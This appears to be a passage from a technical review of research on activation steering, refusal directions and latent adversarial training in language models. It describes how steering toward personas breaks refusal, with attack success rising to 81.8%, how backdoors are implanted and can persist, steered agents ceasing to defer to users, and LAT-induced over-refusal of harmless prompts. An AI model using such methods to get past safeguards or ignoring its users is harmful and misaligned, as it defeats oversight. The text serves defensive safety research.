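A highly conscientious and highly agreeable persona was among the safest on Llama-3.1-8B when prompted, with an ASR of 3.7%. When the researchers instead steered the model toward the same two traits, the ASR rose to 81.8%, the highest of any persona, compared with 66.2% for the steered Dark Triad composite. The ASR rose in all eight domains, including from 2% to 54% for ethics and manipulation and from 4% to 100% for violence. When asked how to plagiarise without getting caught, the prompted model refused, while the steered model praised plagiarism and began listing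 strategies. Li, Yang and colleagues call this the "prosocial persona paradox".

The careless persona, with low conscientiousness, changed in the other direction. It was the most dangerous persona when prompted, with an ASR of 41.4%, but its ASR was only 29.5% when steered. Across all 24 steered personas, the rankings under prompting and steering had a moderate negative correlation (−0.37) that fell just short of statistical significance.

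Trait–refusal alignment explains part of this pattern. For four of the five traits, steering toward the end that points away from refusal gave the higher ASR. For example, high conscientiousness reached 77.2% and low conscientiousness 29.5%, while low neuroticism reached 62.5% and high neuroticism 8.7%. Extraversion was the exception, but its cosine was close to zero.

However, the geometry does not explain the overall level of the ASR. Steering toward low conscientiousness, low openness or low agreeableness moves activations *toward* refusal, so it should have pushed the ASR below the neutral persona's 3 to 4%. Instead, the three personas reached 29.5%, 40.7% and 45.3%. Some of the increase may come from disturbing the activations in any direction.

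### Controls for steering strength

Li, Yang and colleagues tested whether the ranking reversed only because steering imposes the personas more forcefully than a prompt does. They repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with five of the personas at five strengths. The reversal was clearest at the lowest strength, 0.25 (a correlation of −0.90), even though the mean ASR there was 11.3%, below the average for prompting. At the highest strength, 2.0, the mean ASR reached 70.2% and the correlation weakened to −0.50. The high-conscientiousness, high-agreeableness persona was not safer than the careless one at any strength. The correlations are rough because they rest on only five personas, but simply strengthening the prompted personas would not reverse their order.

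In a second check, a judge model rated how strongly answers to 50 everyday prompts expressed each persona. Of the steering strengths tested, 1.0, the strength used in the main experiment, matched the prompted personas most closely overall. At that strength, the conscientious, agreeable persona still had an ASR of 81.8%, compared with 3.8% when prompted.

The third control used five neutral example exchanges without any persona. This lowered the ASR from 3.3% to 2.8%, so the examples make a model slightly safer by themselves. The low rates for prompts with examples therefore cannot be attributed to the persona alone.

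### Differences between models

The other three models showed a different pattern. The table gives the ASR in per cent for the neutral persona, then each method's average over the other 24 personas.

| Model | Neutral persona, prompted | System prompt | Prompt with examples | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3 | 17.3 | 5.9 | 61.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7 | 31.6 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8 | 25.2 | 22.5 | 9.4 |
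| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3 | 28.9 | 23.0 | 3.5 |

The paradox was absent on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-27B. When steered, the conscientious, agreeable persona had an attack success rate of 11.5% on Gemma and 1.5% on Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 12.3% and 6.8% when prompted. A weaker form of the paradox remained on Qwen3.5-9B, where steering raised the persona's rate from 7.5% to 23.5%, even though steering was safer than prompting on average.

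Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that the safety mechanisms of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-27B withstand this kind of perturbation. But they matched the steering strength to the prompts only on Llama, and used a strength of 1.0 on every model. A vector of that length may be too short to change the personality of a model with much longer activations. On Gemma, every steered persona, from the kindest to the psychopathic one, had an ASR between 9.5% and 11.7%. These rates are close to the neutral 10.7%, as they would also be if the steering had hardly any effect.

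The ranking of prompted personas by danger was much more consistent between models, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.96. A developer who tests only prompts could therefore get a similar, reassuring ranking on every model and still miss the problem on Llama.

Reasoning at length before answering did not reliably protect models. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the conscientious, agreeable persona had an attack success rate of 6.3% when prompted and 60.0% when steered at strength 4, the highest steered rate of the ten personas tested. In a smaller test at strength 1, it reached 51.2%, compared with 33.8% for the careless persona. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, averaged 9.3% under steering and showed no clear paradox.

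All these results come from adding vectors while a model runs. LPA instead trains the model on conscientious or agreeable statements, and the results do not directly predict the effect of that training.

### Alignment with refusal as a warning sign

A separate group, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), tested whether a steering vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction predicts how much it weakens refusal in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy, openness and claims of self-awareness. They then gave the steered models harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, both directly and inside two simple jailbreak templates.

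On direct requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. One exception was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which gave harmful answers to 4% of direct requests without steering and to 42% when steered toward self-awareness. With the templates, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the behaviour. The Qwen2.5 model gave harmful answers to 80% of requests when steering toward self-awareness was combined with a template.

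Again, the meaning of a behaviour did not reliably predict how steering toward it would affect safety. Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally made the models less safe, as one might expect of more compliant models, but steering toward coordination with other AIs made them refuse more harmful requests. Steering against LGBTQ rights also lowered the attack success rate, but it made the models refuse many more harmless requests.

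For each vector, the researchers calculated how much the ASR rose per unit of steering strength, then compared this slope with the vector's cosine. Under the template with the clearest effect, the cosine explained 85 to 91% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, so this range probably shows the relationship at its strongest. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, the ASR rose about 19 points more per unit of strength when the cosine was 0.1 lower. The smallest, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no relationship.

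If overlap with refusal caused the damage, removing the overlap should repair it. Li, Fastowski and colleagues subtracted the refusal component from each vector before adding the vector to the activations:

$$v_{\perp} = v - \langle v, r\rangle\, r$$

This leaves most of a vector in place. With a cosine of −0.3, for example, the remainder has 95% of the original length, because √(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.95. In the five larger models, the subtraction reduced the average change in ASR by only about 15 to 25%. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model under one template, the change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

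The refusal component therefore causes some of the damage but apparently not most of it, even though the cosine predicts the damage so well. Li, Fastowski and colleagues offer two explanations. Refusal may depend on several directions, so a vector at right angles to one can still overlap with others. Later layers may also turn the remaining vector into a change along the refusal direction. A developer cannot make a steering vector safe just by removing its overlap with one refusal direction.

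### Predicting side effects

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls* suggests computing a vector's cosine with the refusal direction before using it, as a quick safety check. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* found that this check failed. The researchers steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B along directions for about 50 behaviours and had a judge model score the answers on 67 behaviours, including strictness of refusal. For the check to be useful, a vector's cosine with refusal would need a clear positive correlation with its measured effect on refusal. The correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, with confidence intervals that excluded anything above 0.19.

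Li, Fastowski and colleagues used clearly harmful requests and jailbreak templates, whereas the forecasting study used ordinary and borderline requests, such as one from a user who mentions an authorised security test and asks how a common password attack works. The cosine may matter more when a jailbreak has already weakened a refusal. Both experiments included Qwen2.5-7B, so differences between models cannot explain the whole disagreement. A cosine near zero is therefore not good evidence that a vector is safe.

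A more general weakness of cosines is that they are the same whichever of the two traits is steered, while the side effects can have opposite signs. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of traits with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had effects of opposite sign. Plain cosines explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%.

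The researchers therefore built a predictor that treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently:

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = \langle W v_i,\, p_j\rangle$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction used to steer behaviour i, and $p_j$ is a probe, a vector that detects behaviour j in activations at a later layer. The matrix W estimates how a change at the steering layer affects activations at that later layer. The researchers fitted both W and the probes on 1,000 to 2,000 answers from each unsteered model. Measuring the side effects directly took about 128,000 steered answers per model.

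An invented example with two-entry vectors shows how the formula can give two traits opposite effects on each other. Suppose W leaves vectors unchanged. Thoroughness has the steering direction (1, 0) and the probe (1, −0.5), while uncertainty has the steering direction (0, 1) and the probe (0.5, 1). Steering toward thoroughness gives an uncertainty score of 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 0.5. Steering toward uncertainty gives a thoroughness score of 0 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5. The cosine between the two steering directions is 0, which would suggest no side effect.

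Among the 10% of side effects that the formula predicted to be largest, it gave the right sign in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was only 1 to 4 points more accurate than plain cosines on the same pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. Its main practical advantage over cosines is that it also covers behaviours for which no working steering direction exists. It was worse at predicting the size of an effect, which depended mostly on how sensitive the affected behaviour was to steering. A developer could use the formula to decide what to test first, but it gets the sign wrong roughly one time in four, which is too often for it to replace a test of refusal.

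### Entanglement between traits

The Big Five directions also overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, Li, Yang and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.44 between conscientiousness and agreeableness, 0.47 between openness and extraversion, and −0.36 between conscientiousness and neuroticism. They describe the directions as weakly correlated on average, with a mean cosine of 0.09, but positive and negative values partly cancel when averaged. In Qwen3.5-9B, conscientiousness and agreeableness had a cosine of 0.65.

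Combined steering is stronger when the trait vectors overlap. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a sum of length √2 ≈ 1.41. If the cosine between them is 0.44, the sum has a length of √(2 + 2 × 0.44) ≈ 1.70, about a fifth more. The persona in the paradox combined two traits whose vectors overlapped in this way and both pointed away from refusal.

Even perpendicular directions can affect the same behaviour. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) extracted directions for five traits of AI agents from Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference. No two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.09. The steered model worked through 50 scenarios in which it could search the web, run code, use files or ask the user for help.

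All five vectors made the model ask the user questions less often. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user, compared with 5% with the autonomy vector. Even the deference vector made the model less deferential by this measure. Yap concludes that the vectors mainly shift the same disposition, whether to act independently or defer to the user, while the actions the model chooses vary by vector. With the autonomy vector, 48% of tool calls ran code, whereas with the tool-use vector, 88% were web searches.

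The evidence for a single disposition is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers. Yap counted a run as autonomous if the model never asked the user a question, even if the model did nothing. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration had the largest measured effects on autonomy, but they mostly made the model ask less without making it do anything else instead. The useful evidence comes mainly from the other three vectors, which did make the model act more often. It is also limited to one model and only 50 scenarios per setting. Still, those three vectors show that nearly perpendicular directions can push behaviour the same way.

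The main evidence that traits can be combined comes from *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the source of the near-proportional steering results that Lambert describes. The researchers steered a model with sums and differences of Big Five vectors, then scored its answers to scenarios based on a personality questionnaire. Adding the vectors for "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. On a separate personality benchmark, steering Llama-3-8B scored 9.60, compared with 9.61 for a model fine-tuned for each trait.

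Steering had much less effect on some traits than on others. At strength 2, the "careless" vector raised the judge's score for carelessness from 2.8 to 96.2 out of 100, while the "self-interested" vector raised the score for self-interest only from 7.7 to 20.8. Feng and colleagues attribute the weaker effects to safety training, but warn that steering can still induce other risky traits and recommend extra safeguards.

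These results are compatible with the paradox. Two vectors' effects on personality questionnaire scores can add up predictably while their sum also affects refusal, which the questionnaire does not measure.

Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, tested composition by trying to rebuild a joint direction from single ones. They used eight psychological functions from Carl Jung's typology and more than 2,100 fictional characters, each with a self-description and a score for every function. For a pair of functions, they computed the joint direction from the difference in activations between the ten characters with the highest combined score and the ten with the lowest. They then approximated it with a weighted sum of the two functions' single directions. The matching pair gave a better approximation than unrelated pairs in the 12 combinations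 tested, but a substantial part of each joint direction remained unexplained. Some of this could be noise from averaging over only ten characters. Zai and colleagues also leave open whether the unexplained part matters for behaviour.

Adding trait vectors therefore seems a reasonable approximation for the traits themselves, but it is much less reliable for behaviours left out of the calculation.

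### Hewitt's critique of linearity

All these methods assume that a direction has a stable meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) argues that researchers should not build on this assumption. Hewitt criticizes two parts of the hypothesis: that a longer vector means more of the same concept, and that the sum of two vectors represents both concepts together.

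Hewitt countered the first by constructing a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks, but only one at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment. Hewitt countered the second by constructing two vectors that each steer toward their own task, but whose sum steers toward an unrelated third one.

One objection is that these vectors are artificial. Hewitt found them by gradient descent, an optimisation method that can search for such odd behaviour, whereas most trait directions are differences of means. Hewitt answers that an average of activations in a high-dimensional space is no more natural, and that optimised vectors often steer better. Anyone who wants to exclude optimised vectors should give and defend a precise definition of "natural". Hewitt accepts that such a definition may exist and that some directions may truly be linear.

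The experiments show that a model *can* respond to one direction in several unrelated ways, but not that ordinary trait directions usually behave like this. The near-proportional results of Feng and colleagues are evidence against that broader claim, at least for strengths from −1 to 2. The measured results, including the 81.8% ASR on Llama, are still valid because they are observations of the model's behavior and do not depend on any theory of directions. The projection formula is also still geometrically correct, but refusals may not fall in proportion when the projection falls by 1.2.

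Hewitt's critique undermines predictions that go beyond the tested conditions. A vector that is safe at strength 1 may not be safe at strength 2, and two vectors that are safe separately may not be safe together. Yap's tool-use vector, which was not designed to produce odd behavior, is a mild example. The model made no tool calls in 38% of scenarios without steering, 58% at strength 2, and 26% at strength 3. At strength 3, it also made more than three times as many calls as it did without steering. Developers who steer a model would therefore need to test refusal at the exact strengths and combinations they plan to use.

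## The latent adversarial training algorithm

For each training example, latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for the small change to the activations that does the most damage, whereas steering adds a vector chosen in advance. LAT repeats the search after each round of weight updates because the old change may no longer be the most damaging.

### Adversarial training and the problem of text

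LAT is a variant of adversarial training, a standard method for image classifiers. Someone can often change the pixels of a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier gives the wrong label. Adversarial training finds such changes and trains the classifier on them. For a model M with weights θ, training images $x_i$ and correct labels $y_i$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(M_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

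The loss L is large when the model's output is far from the correct label. The inner maximisation finds the change δ to each image, no larger than ε, that increases the loss the most. The outer minimisation then changes the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images.

The inner problem is manageable for images because a pixel value can change by any small amount, and the gradient of the loss shows which way to change it. Text is made of discrete tokens, so a gradient cannot directly produce a better prompt. Trying every prompt is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ strings of just 20 tokens. R2D2, the model trained to withstand GCG, learned from token strings that GCG found through a slow search during training.

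Some failures might escape any search over prompts. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, worried about a model that performs well throughout training but behaves unacceptably on some other input. Adam Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, gave the example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. Nobody could produce that input without solving the problem. But the model must somehow represent internally that the solution is present, and an adversary that can edit activations only has to change that representation. Researchers had already trained image classifiers against perturbed activations, mostly to resist small pixel changes with less computation. Jermyn proposed the method as a defence against failures that nobody can find an input to trigger.

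### Untargeted and targeted objectives

To write LAT down, split the model into two parts. The feature extractor f consists of the layers up to a chosen point and turns a prompt into activations. The decoder g consists of the remaining layers and turns those activations into probabilities for the next token. Casper and colleagues use the objective

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

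The only difference from ordinary adversarial training is that δ now comes after f. Activations are continuous, so gradients work again.

This version is untargeted: the adversary pushes the model away from the correct answer y, in whatever direction raises the loss fastest. If y is a refusal, the adversary can succeed by making the model produce gibberish, which is not a refusal but does no harm either. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore gave the adversary a specific bad answer ỹ to aim for, such as actual instructions for the harmful request. Targeted LAT has two separate objectives, one for the adversary and one for the model:

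$$\min_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big) \qquad\qquad \min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Each training example in targeted LAT needs a prompt, a good answer and a bad answer. Developers therefore need to know roughly what the failure looks like, but not which prompt would cause it.

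For jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues used both answers in both objectives. Writing P for the probability that the perturbed model gives to an answer, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(\tilde{y}) - \log\big(1 - P(y)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} = -\log P(y) - \log\big(1 - P(\tilde{y})\big)$$

The first term of each loss favors one answer, and the second penalizes the other. The two losses use the same formula with the answers swapped.

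### One training step

A training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of prompts and produces activations at the chosen layers. The inner adversary, which is an optimisation procedure and not a second model, then looks for a perturbation by projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats two operations. First it moves δ a small distance η in the direction that lowers the attack loss. Then, if δ has become longer than ε, it shortens δ to length ε without changing its direction:

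$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \eta\,\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \delta \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}\right)$$

The double bars with the subscript 2 denote ordinary (L2) length, so the perturbed activation must stay within a ball of radius ε around the original. With ε = 2, for example, a perturbation of (3, 4) has length 5 and shrinks to (1.2, 1.6).

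The adversary perturbs only the activations of the prompt's tokens. The bad answer follows the prompt while the adversary searches for a perturbation, but the good answer replaces it when the model's weights are updated. A perturbation fitted to the bad answer's tokens would make no sense on the good answer's tokens. The restriction also makes the attack resemble a jailbreak, in which the attacker changes the prompt and the model writes the answer.

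The outer step holds the perturbation δ fixed and updates the weights to lower the defence loss. It often makes several updates, because finding δ has already taken many passes through the model.

Training on the defence loss alone might produce a model that refuses everything, so most versions add a loss on benign data, which they calculate without any perturbation. Sheshadri and colleagues used two kinds. The first is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of good answers from a set of everyday conversations. The second penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model and a frozen copy of the original, a measure of how far their predictions have moved apart:

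$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{t} P_{\text{old}}(t)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{old}}(t)}{P_{\text{new}}(t)}$$

The sum runs over the possible next tokens t. If the old model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the new one gives 0.5 to each, the divergence is 0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 ≈ 0.08. The divergence is 0 if both models give every token the same probability.

SFT trains the model to imitate the benign dataset, which can weaken a strong model if the dataset's answers are worse than its own. The KL penalty only penalises departures from the model's previous behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues used SFT with Llama 2 and the KL penalty with the more capable Llama 3, and generally got better results with the KL penalty. Merzouk and colleagues used neither when they trained on personality statements.

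The complete loop for targeted LAT is short:

```
for each batch of (prompt x, good answer y, bad answer ỹ):

    δ ← 0 at the prompt tokens of each chosen layer
    repeat K times:                              # inner adversary
        δ ← δ − η · gradient of L_attack with respect to δ
        at each layer, if ‖δ‖ > ε:  δ ← ε · δ / ‖δ‖

    repeat M times:                              # outer step
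        L ← L_defence (with δ) + L_benign (without δ)
        θ ← θ − (learning rate) · gradient of L with respect to θ
```

### A toy case

A model with a single decision to make shows how this training can cause over-refusal. Suppose a prompt's activation h has two entries, and the decoder turns it into a refusal logit z, a score that determines the probability of refusal:

$$z = w \cdot h + b, \qquad P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

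The readout w is (0.6, 0.8) and the bias b starts at 0. A harmful request has the activation (1, 1), so its logit is 1.4 and the model refuses with probability 0.80.

The adversary now applies a perturbation of size 2. The most damaging direction is opposite the readout vector, so δ = −2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.2, −1.6). The activation becomes (−0.2, −0.6), the logit falls to −0.6, and the probability of refusal drops to 0.35. In a real network, the most damaging direction changes from point to point, which is why PGD takes many small steps.

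The outer step can fix this by raising the bias by 1, which raises the logit under attack to 0.4 and the probability of refusal to 0.60. But the bias applies to every request. For a harmless request with the activation (0.1, −0.7), the logit rises from −0.5 to 0.5 and the probability of refusal from 0.38 to 0.62.

A benign loss limits this change but doesn't eliminate the conflict. Suppose the harmless request is in the benign data and both losses count equally. Raising the bias by 1 lowers the loss on the harmful request from 1.04 to 0.51, but raises the loss on the harmless one from 0.47 to 0.97. The sum of the two losses is lowest when the bias is raised by 0.55. The model then refuses the harmful request under attack with a probability of 0.49, which is too low, and the harmless one with a probability of 0.51, which is too high.

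Changing the readout would not solve the problem, because the two activations are only 1.92 apart and an adversary with a radius of 2 can move the harmful activation exactly onto the harmless one. The decoder then receives the same input for both requests and has to treat them alike. The solution must therefore use a smaller radius or change the feature extractor so that it places the two requests further apart. LAT can do the latter, since it also trains the layers before the perturbation, but nothing in the defence loss specifically rewards it. The training signal has to come from benign examples that resemble harmful ones, and everyday conversations contain few of those. In tests by Merzouk and colleagues, Qwen3-8B refused 99% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard-1K after standard LAT, compared with 53% before.

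### Choosing the layers and the radius

An adversary with too much freedom can always make the model fail, and training against it teaches the model nothing useful. Jermyn pointed out that if a model is being trained never to write the word "kill", an adversary at the final layer can push the activation toward that word. Jermyn suggested keeping the adversary out of the last few layers, limiting the size of each change, and letting it alter only perhaps 10% of the entries in a layer.

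Later versions mostly replaced these rules with the L2 ball, which limits the perturbation's overall length. In an activation with 4,096 entries, a perturbation of length 6 can change one entry by 6 or every entry by about 0.09. In the version by Sheshadri and colleagues, the limit applies to each layer separately. Since layers add to the residual stream, perturbations of length 2 at four layers could together move it by up to 8, not counting the effects of the layers in between.

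Casper and colleagues perturbed one fairly early layer, such as layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from perturbing several layers at once and settled on four, spread evenly through the model. Later recipes follow this rule loosely. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, compared their own defence with LAT. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) used LAT to stop models from leaking confidential information. The table compares their settings with those for LPA.

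| Source | Model | Layers perturbed | Radius ε | PGD steps | Weight updates per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assogba and colleagues | Four chat models, 2 to 9 billion parameters | Embedding, 8, 16, 24 | 6 | 16 | 4 |
| Merzouk and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Embedding, 8, 16, 24, 30 | 6 | 16 | 4 |
| *Trusted Model Environment* | OLMo-2-7B | 6, 14, 22, 29 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

The embedding is the token's starting vector, before the first layer. The same layer number can correspond to different relative depths in different models. Layer 24 is three quarters of the way through a 32-layer model, but little more than halfway through the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B, one of the four models that Assogba and colleagues trained. Radii, like steering strengths, are hard to compare between models because the length of activations varies.

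Nobody has a principled way to choose the radius ε. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that its size is hard to interpret, and Sheshadri and colleagues selected it by trying several values. If ε is too small, the perturbations never reach the failure, and if it is too large, the model is forced to treat different requests alike, as in the toy case. Jermyn suggested starting with a tightly limited adversary and loosening the limits as the model improves.

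Limiting perturbations to a ball treats all directions equally, although activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Casper and colleagues tried rescaling the perturbations to account for this variation and found no clear difference. They also clipped perturbed activations to the range of unperturbed activations in the same batch, to keep the adversary out of irrelevant regions. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a similar rescaling when training a model to forget the Harry Potter books. The model forgot less but kept more of its general ability.

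LAT is hard to set up, even though its training loop is short. Sheshadri and colleagues report that results depended on the dataset, the layers and the radius, and that training was unstable without benign fine-tuning and safeguards against numerical errors. The recipe in *Trusted Model Environment* also leaves out tokens of the bad answer once their log-probability is below −5 (a probability of about 0.7%). Pushing such unlikely tokens down further would change the weights for little benefit.

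### The threat model

LAT trains a model against an adversary that edits its activations, to prepare it for attackers who usually cannot do so. Casper and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers with access to the model's internals. They want the model to cope with inputs that differ from its training data in unforeseen ways, including new jailbreaks and the secret triggers that set off hidden behaviours (trojans).

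The talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares this with construction. Engineers may design a building to carry five times its maximum expected load because they cannot foresee every stress. The comparison works only if an activation attack is a stronger version of the stress that prompts apply, since the ability to carry extra weight does not necessarily protect a building from a different kind of stress, such as fire.

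The distinction matters most for models with public weights, because anyone who downloads one can steer its activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) tested a LAT-trained version of Llama-3-8B that withstood a simple prompt attack but still gave harmful answers to most requests under activation steering. This is a serious weakness in a downloadable model, but it does not contradict the aim of Casper and colleagues, since users of a hosted chatbot can only type prompts.

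### Whether activation attacks find real failures

The case for LAT depends on the hypothesis that failures hard to trigger with prompts are easier to trigger by changing activations. There is good evidence that attacking activations is easier. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that attacks on activations or weights needed fewer passes through the model than leading prompt attacks. It is less clear that the failures these attacks cause are ones that prompts can also cause.

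Training against latent perturbations may also protect a model from jailbreaks that nobody has discovered. Suppose a jailbreak moves the activations of a request by less than ε. The resulting state lies inside the adversary's ball, so its loss cannot be higher than the worst loss in the ball. A model that behaves well throughout the ball therefore withstands that jailbreak. This guarantee fails if the jailbreak moves the activations further than ε, or if PGD misses the worst point. Jailbreaks also add tokens, and a small perturbation of the original tokens may not reproduce their influence.

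The objection that LAT trains on states no prompt can produce also has a mathematical basis. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) shows that two different prompts almost never produce the same activation. Mishra and colleagues build on this result, arguing that because a model accepts a finite number of prompts, the activations that prompts can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector moves an activation away from one of these points, and the probability of landing exactly on another is zero. The proof covers steering vectors that are random or computed as differences of means. Even if someone designs a vector to match another prompt's activation at one token, the activations of the two sequences almost surely differ at the next.

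Mishra and colleagues also tested this on three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They used an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the prompts from ordinary activations but found no match for steered activations, even at the first token. The closest prompt was usually the original, which still produced the unsteered answer.

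The theorem is not a strong objection to LAT, because it applies to perturbations of any size, including ones far too small to affect the answer. The lack of an exact match is therefore little evidence that a state is unrealistic. For training, perturbed states only need to be close enough to real ones that the same weight changes help with both, and Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness for future work. Casper and colleagues count the unreachable states as an advantage, since a search limited to states that known prompts produce would miss the unknown failures. However, a model may lose some usefulness by learning to defend against states that never occur.

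Another experiment by Mishra and colleagues is more worrying for LAT. They gave Llama-3.2-1B up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the real request. With 32 or more examples, the model often stopped refusing, as it did under steering. Yet the more examples the prompt contained, the further the model's activations were from the steered ones. The prompt and the vector apparently suppressed refusal through different internal mechanisms, so training against one might not protect against the other. However, the experiment used a fixed steering vector, whereas LAT searches for a new perturbation for each example and may find more of these mechanisms.

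The adversary may be unable to flip even an internal switch of the kind Jermyn described. One commenter on the proposal noted that a small perturbation cannot directly flip a switch that only works at a very high value. The adversary would have to find small changes in earlier layers that add up to a large one, which could be as hard as finding the triggering input. Another commenter worried that training might make the switch harder for the adversary to find without removing it, so the adversary would fail during training while the dangerous behaviour remained.

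Che and colleagues tested the link between the two kinds of attack directly. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget hazardous biology, and saved 65 versions of the model. They attacked each version with five prompt attacks and six attacks on activations or weights, and used a multiple-choice test to measure how much of the knowledge came back. Models that were more vulnerable to perturbed activations also tended to be more vulnerable to the best prompt attack. Three underlying components accounted for 89% of the variation in attack success, which suggests that different attacks exploit related weaknesses. Many of the 65 models were successive versions from the same training run, though, so they provide less evidence than 65 independent models would.

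The link between attacks on a model's internals and prompt attacks was weaker for prompt attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team. The clearest predictors of these attacks' success were deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text, not perturbing activations. Che and colleagues also tested nine versions of the same model that differed in their refusal training. They found no reliable correlation between the two kinds of attack, which they attribute to the small sample, although attacks on the models' internals did correlate well with a private multi-turn jailbreak method.

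These results make it plausible that activation attacks and prompt attacks exploit some of the same weaknesses. However, they only compare how vulnerable models are after training, so they do not show whether training against perturbed activations also protects a model from prompt attacks. To test that, researchers have to train models with LAT and then attack them with text.

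## Effects of latent adversarial training on jailbreaks, backdoors and unlearning

Casper and colleagues tested LAT on failures other than jailbreaks. They examined whether it could remove backdoors (also called trojans), which a secret trigger activates, and whether it protected models against kinds of attack missing from the training data. Later in 2024, Sheshadri and colleagues gave the adversary a target and tested jailbreaks, backdoors and the removal of knowledge.

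### Untargeted training on images and text

In each experiment, Casper and colleagues first implanted backdoors by fine-tuning a model on poisoned data. They then fine-tuned it on clean data that contained no triggers, while perturbing it in one of three ways. Ordinary adversarial training perturbed the input image or, for text, the token embeddings. LAT perturbed a hidden layer. The third method added random perturbations of the same size to the hidden layer, to test whether the perturbations needed to be adversarial.

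The researchers repeated the training with several radii and saved several versions of the model from each run. This let them compare each method's best trade-offs between robustness and performance on ordinary data.

LAT worked best on images. Casper and colleagues tested it on ResNet-50, an image classifier, with eight backdoors that each produced a fixed wrong label. Four were triggered by a small patch pasted onto the photograph and four by a natural feature already in some photographs. The tests also included 18 kinds of attack not used in training. LAT produced all the best trade-offs. Measured by the area under the trade-off curve, its improvement was 68% larger than ordinary adversarial training's for the new attacks and for the patch backdoors, but only 1.5% larger for the natural-feature backdoors. Ordinary adversarial training left most versions of the model more vulnerable to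 the new attacks than before.

LAT had only a slight advantage on text classification, where the model had to recognise descriptions of people being injured. LAT's improvement was 1.1% larger for misleading examples written by humans and 1.0% larger for backdoors.

The results for text generation depended on the dataset. Casper and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable answers, and planted eight backdoors, each a keyword that triggered a string of nonsense. They then trained it on 10,000 desirable answers only. With data from BeaverTails, a collection of harmless and harmful answers, LAT was better at making the model forget undesirable text, but ordinary adversarial training was better at removing the backdoors. With a dataset of preferred and rejected answers from the AI company Anthropic, LAT was better at removing the backdoors. The backdoors were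 the same in both experiments, so LAT's success against a hidden behaviour can depend on clean data unrelated to that behaviour.

With all three methods, the second stage of training made a backdoor stronger at certain settings and stopping points. A developer who doesn't know the trigger could easily miss the change, because the model still behaves normally without the trigger.

### Resistance to jailbreaks

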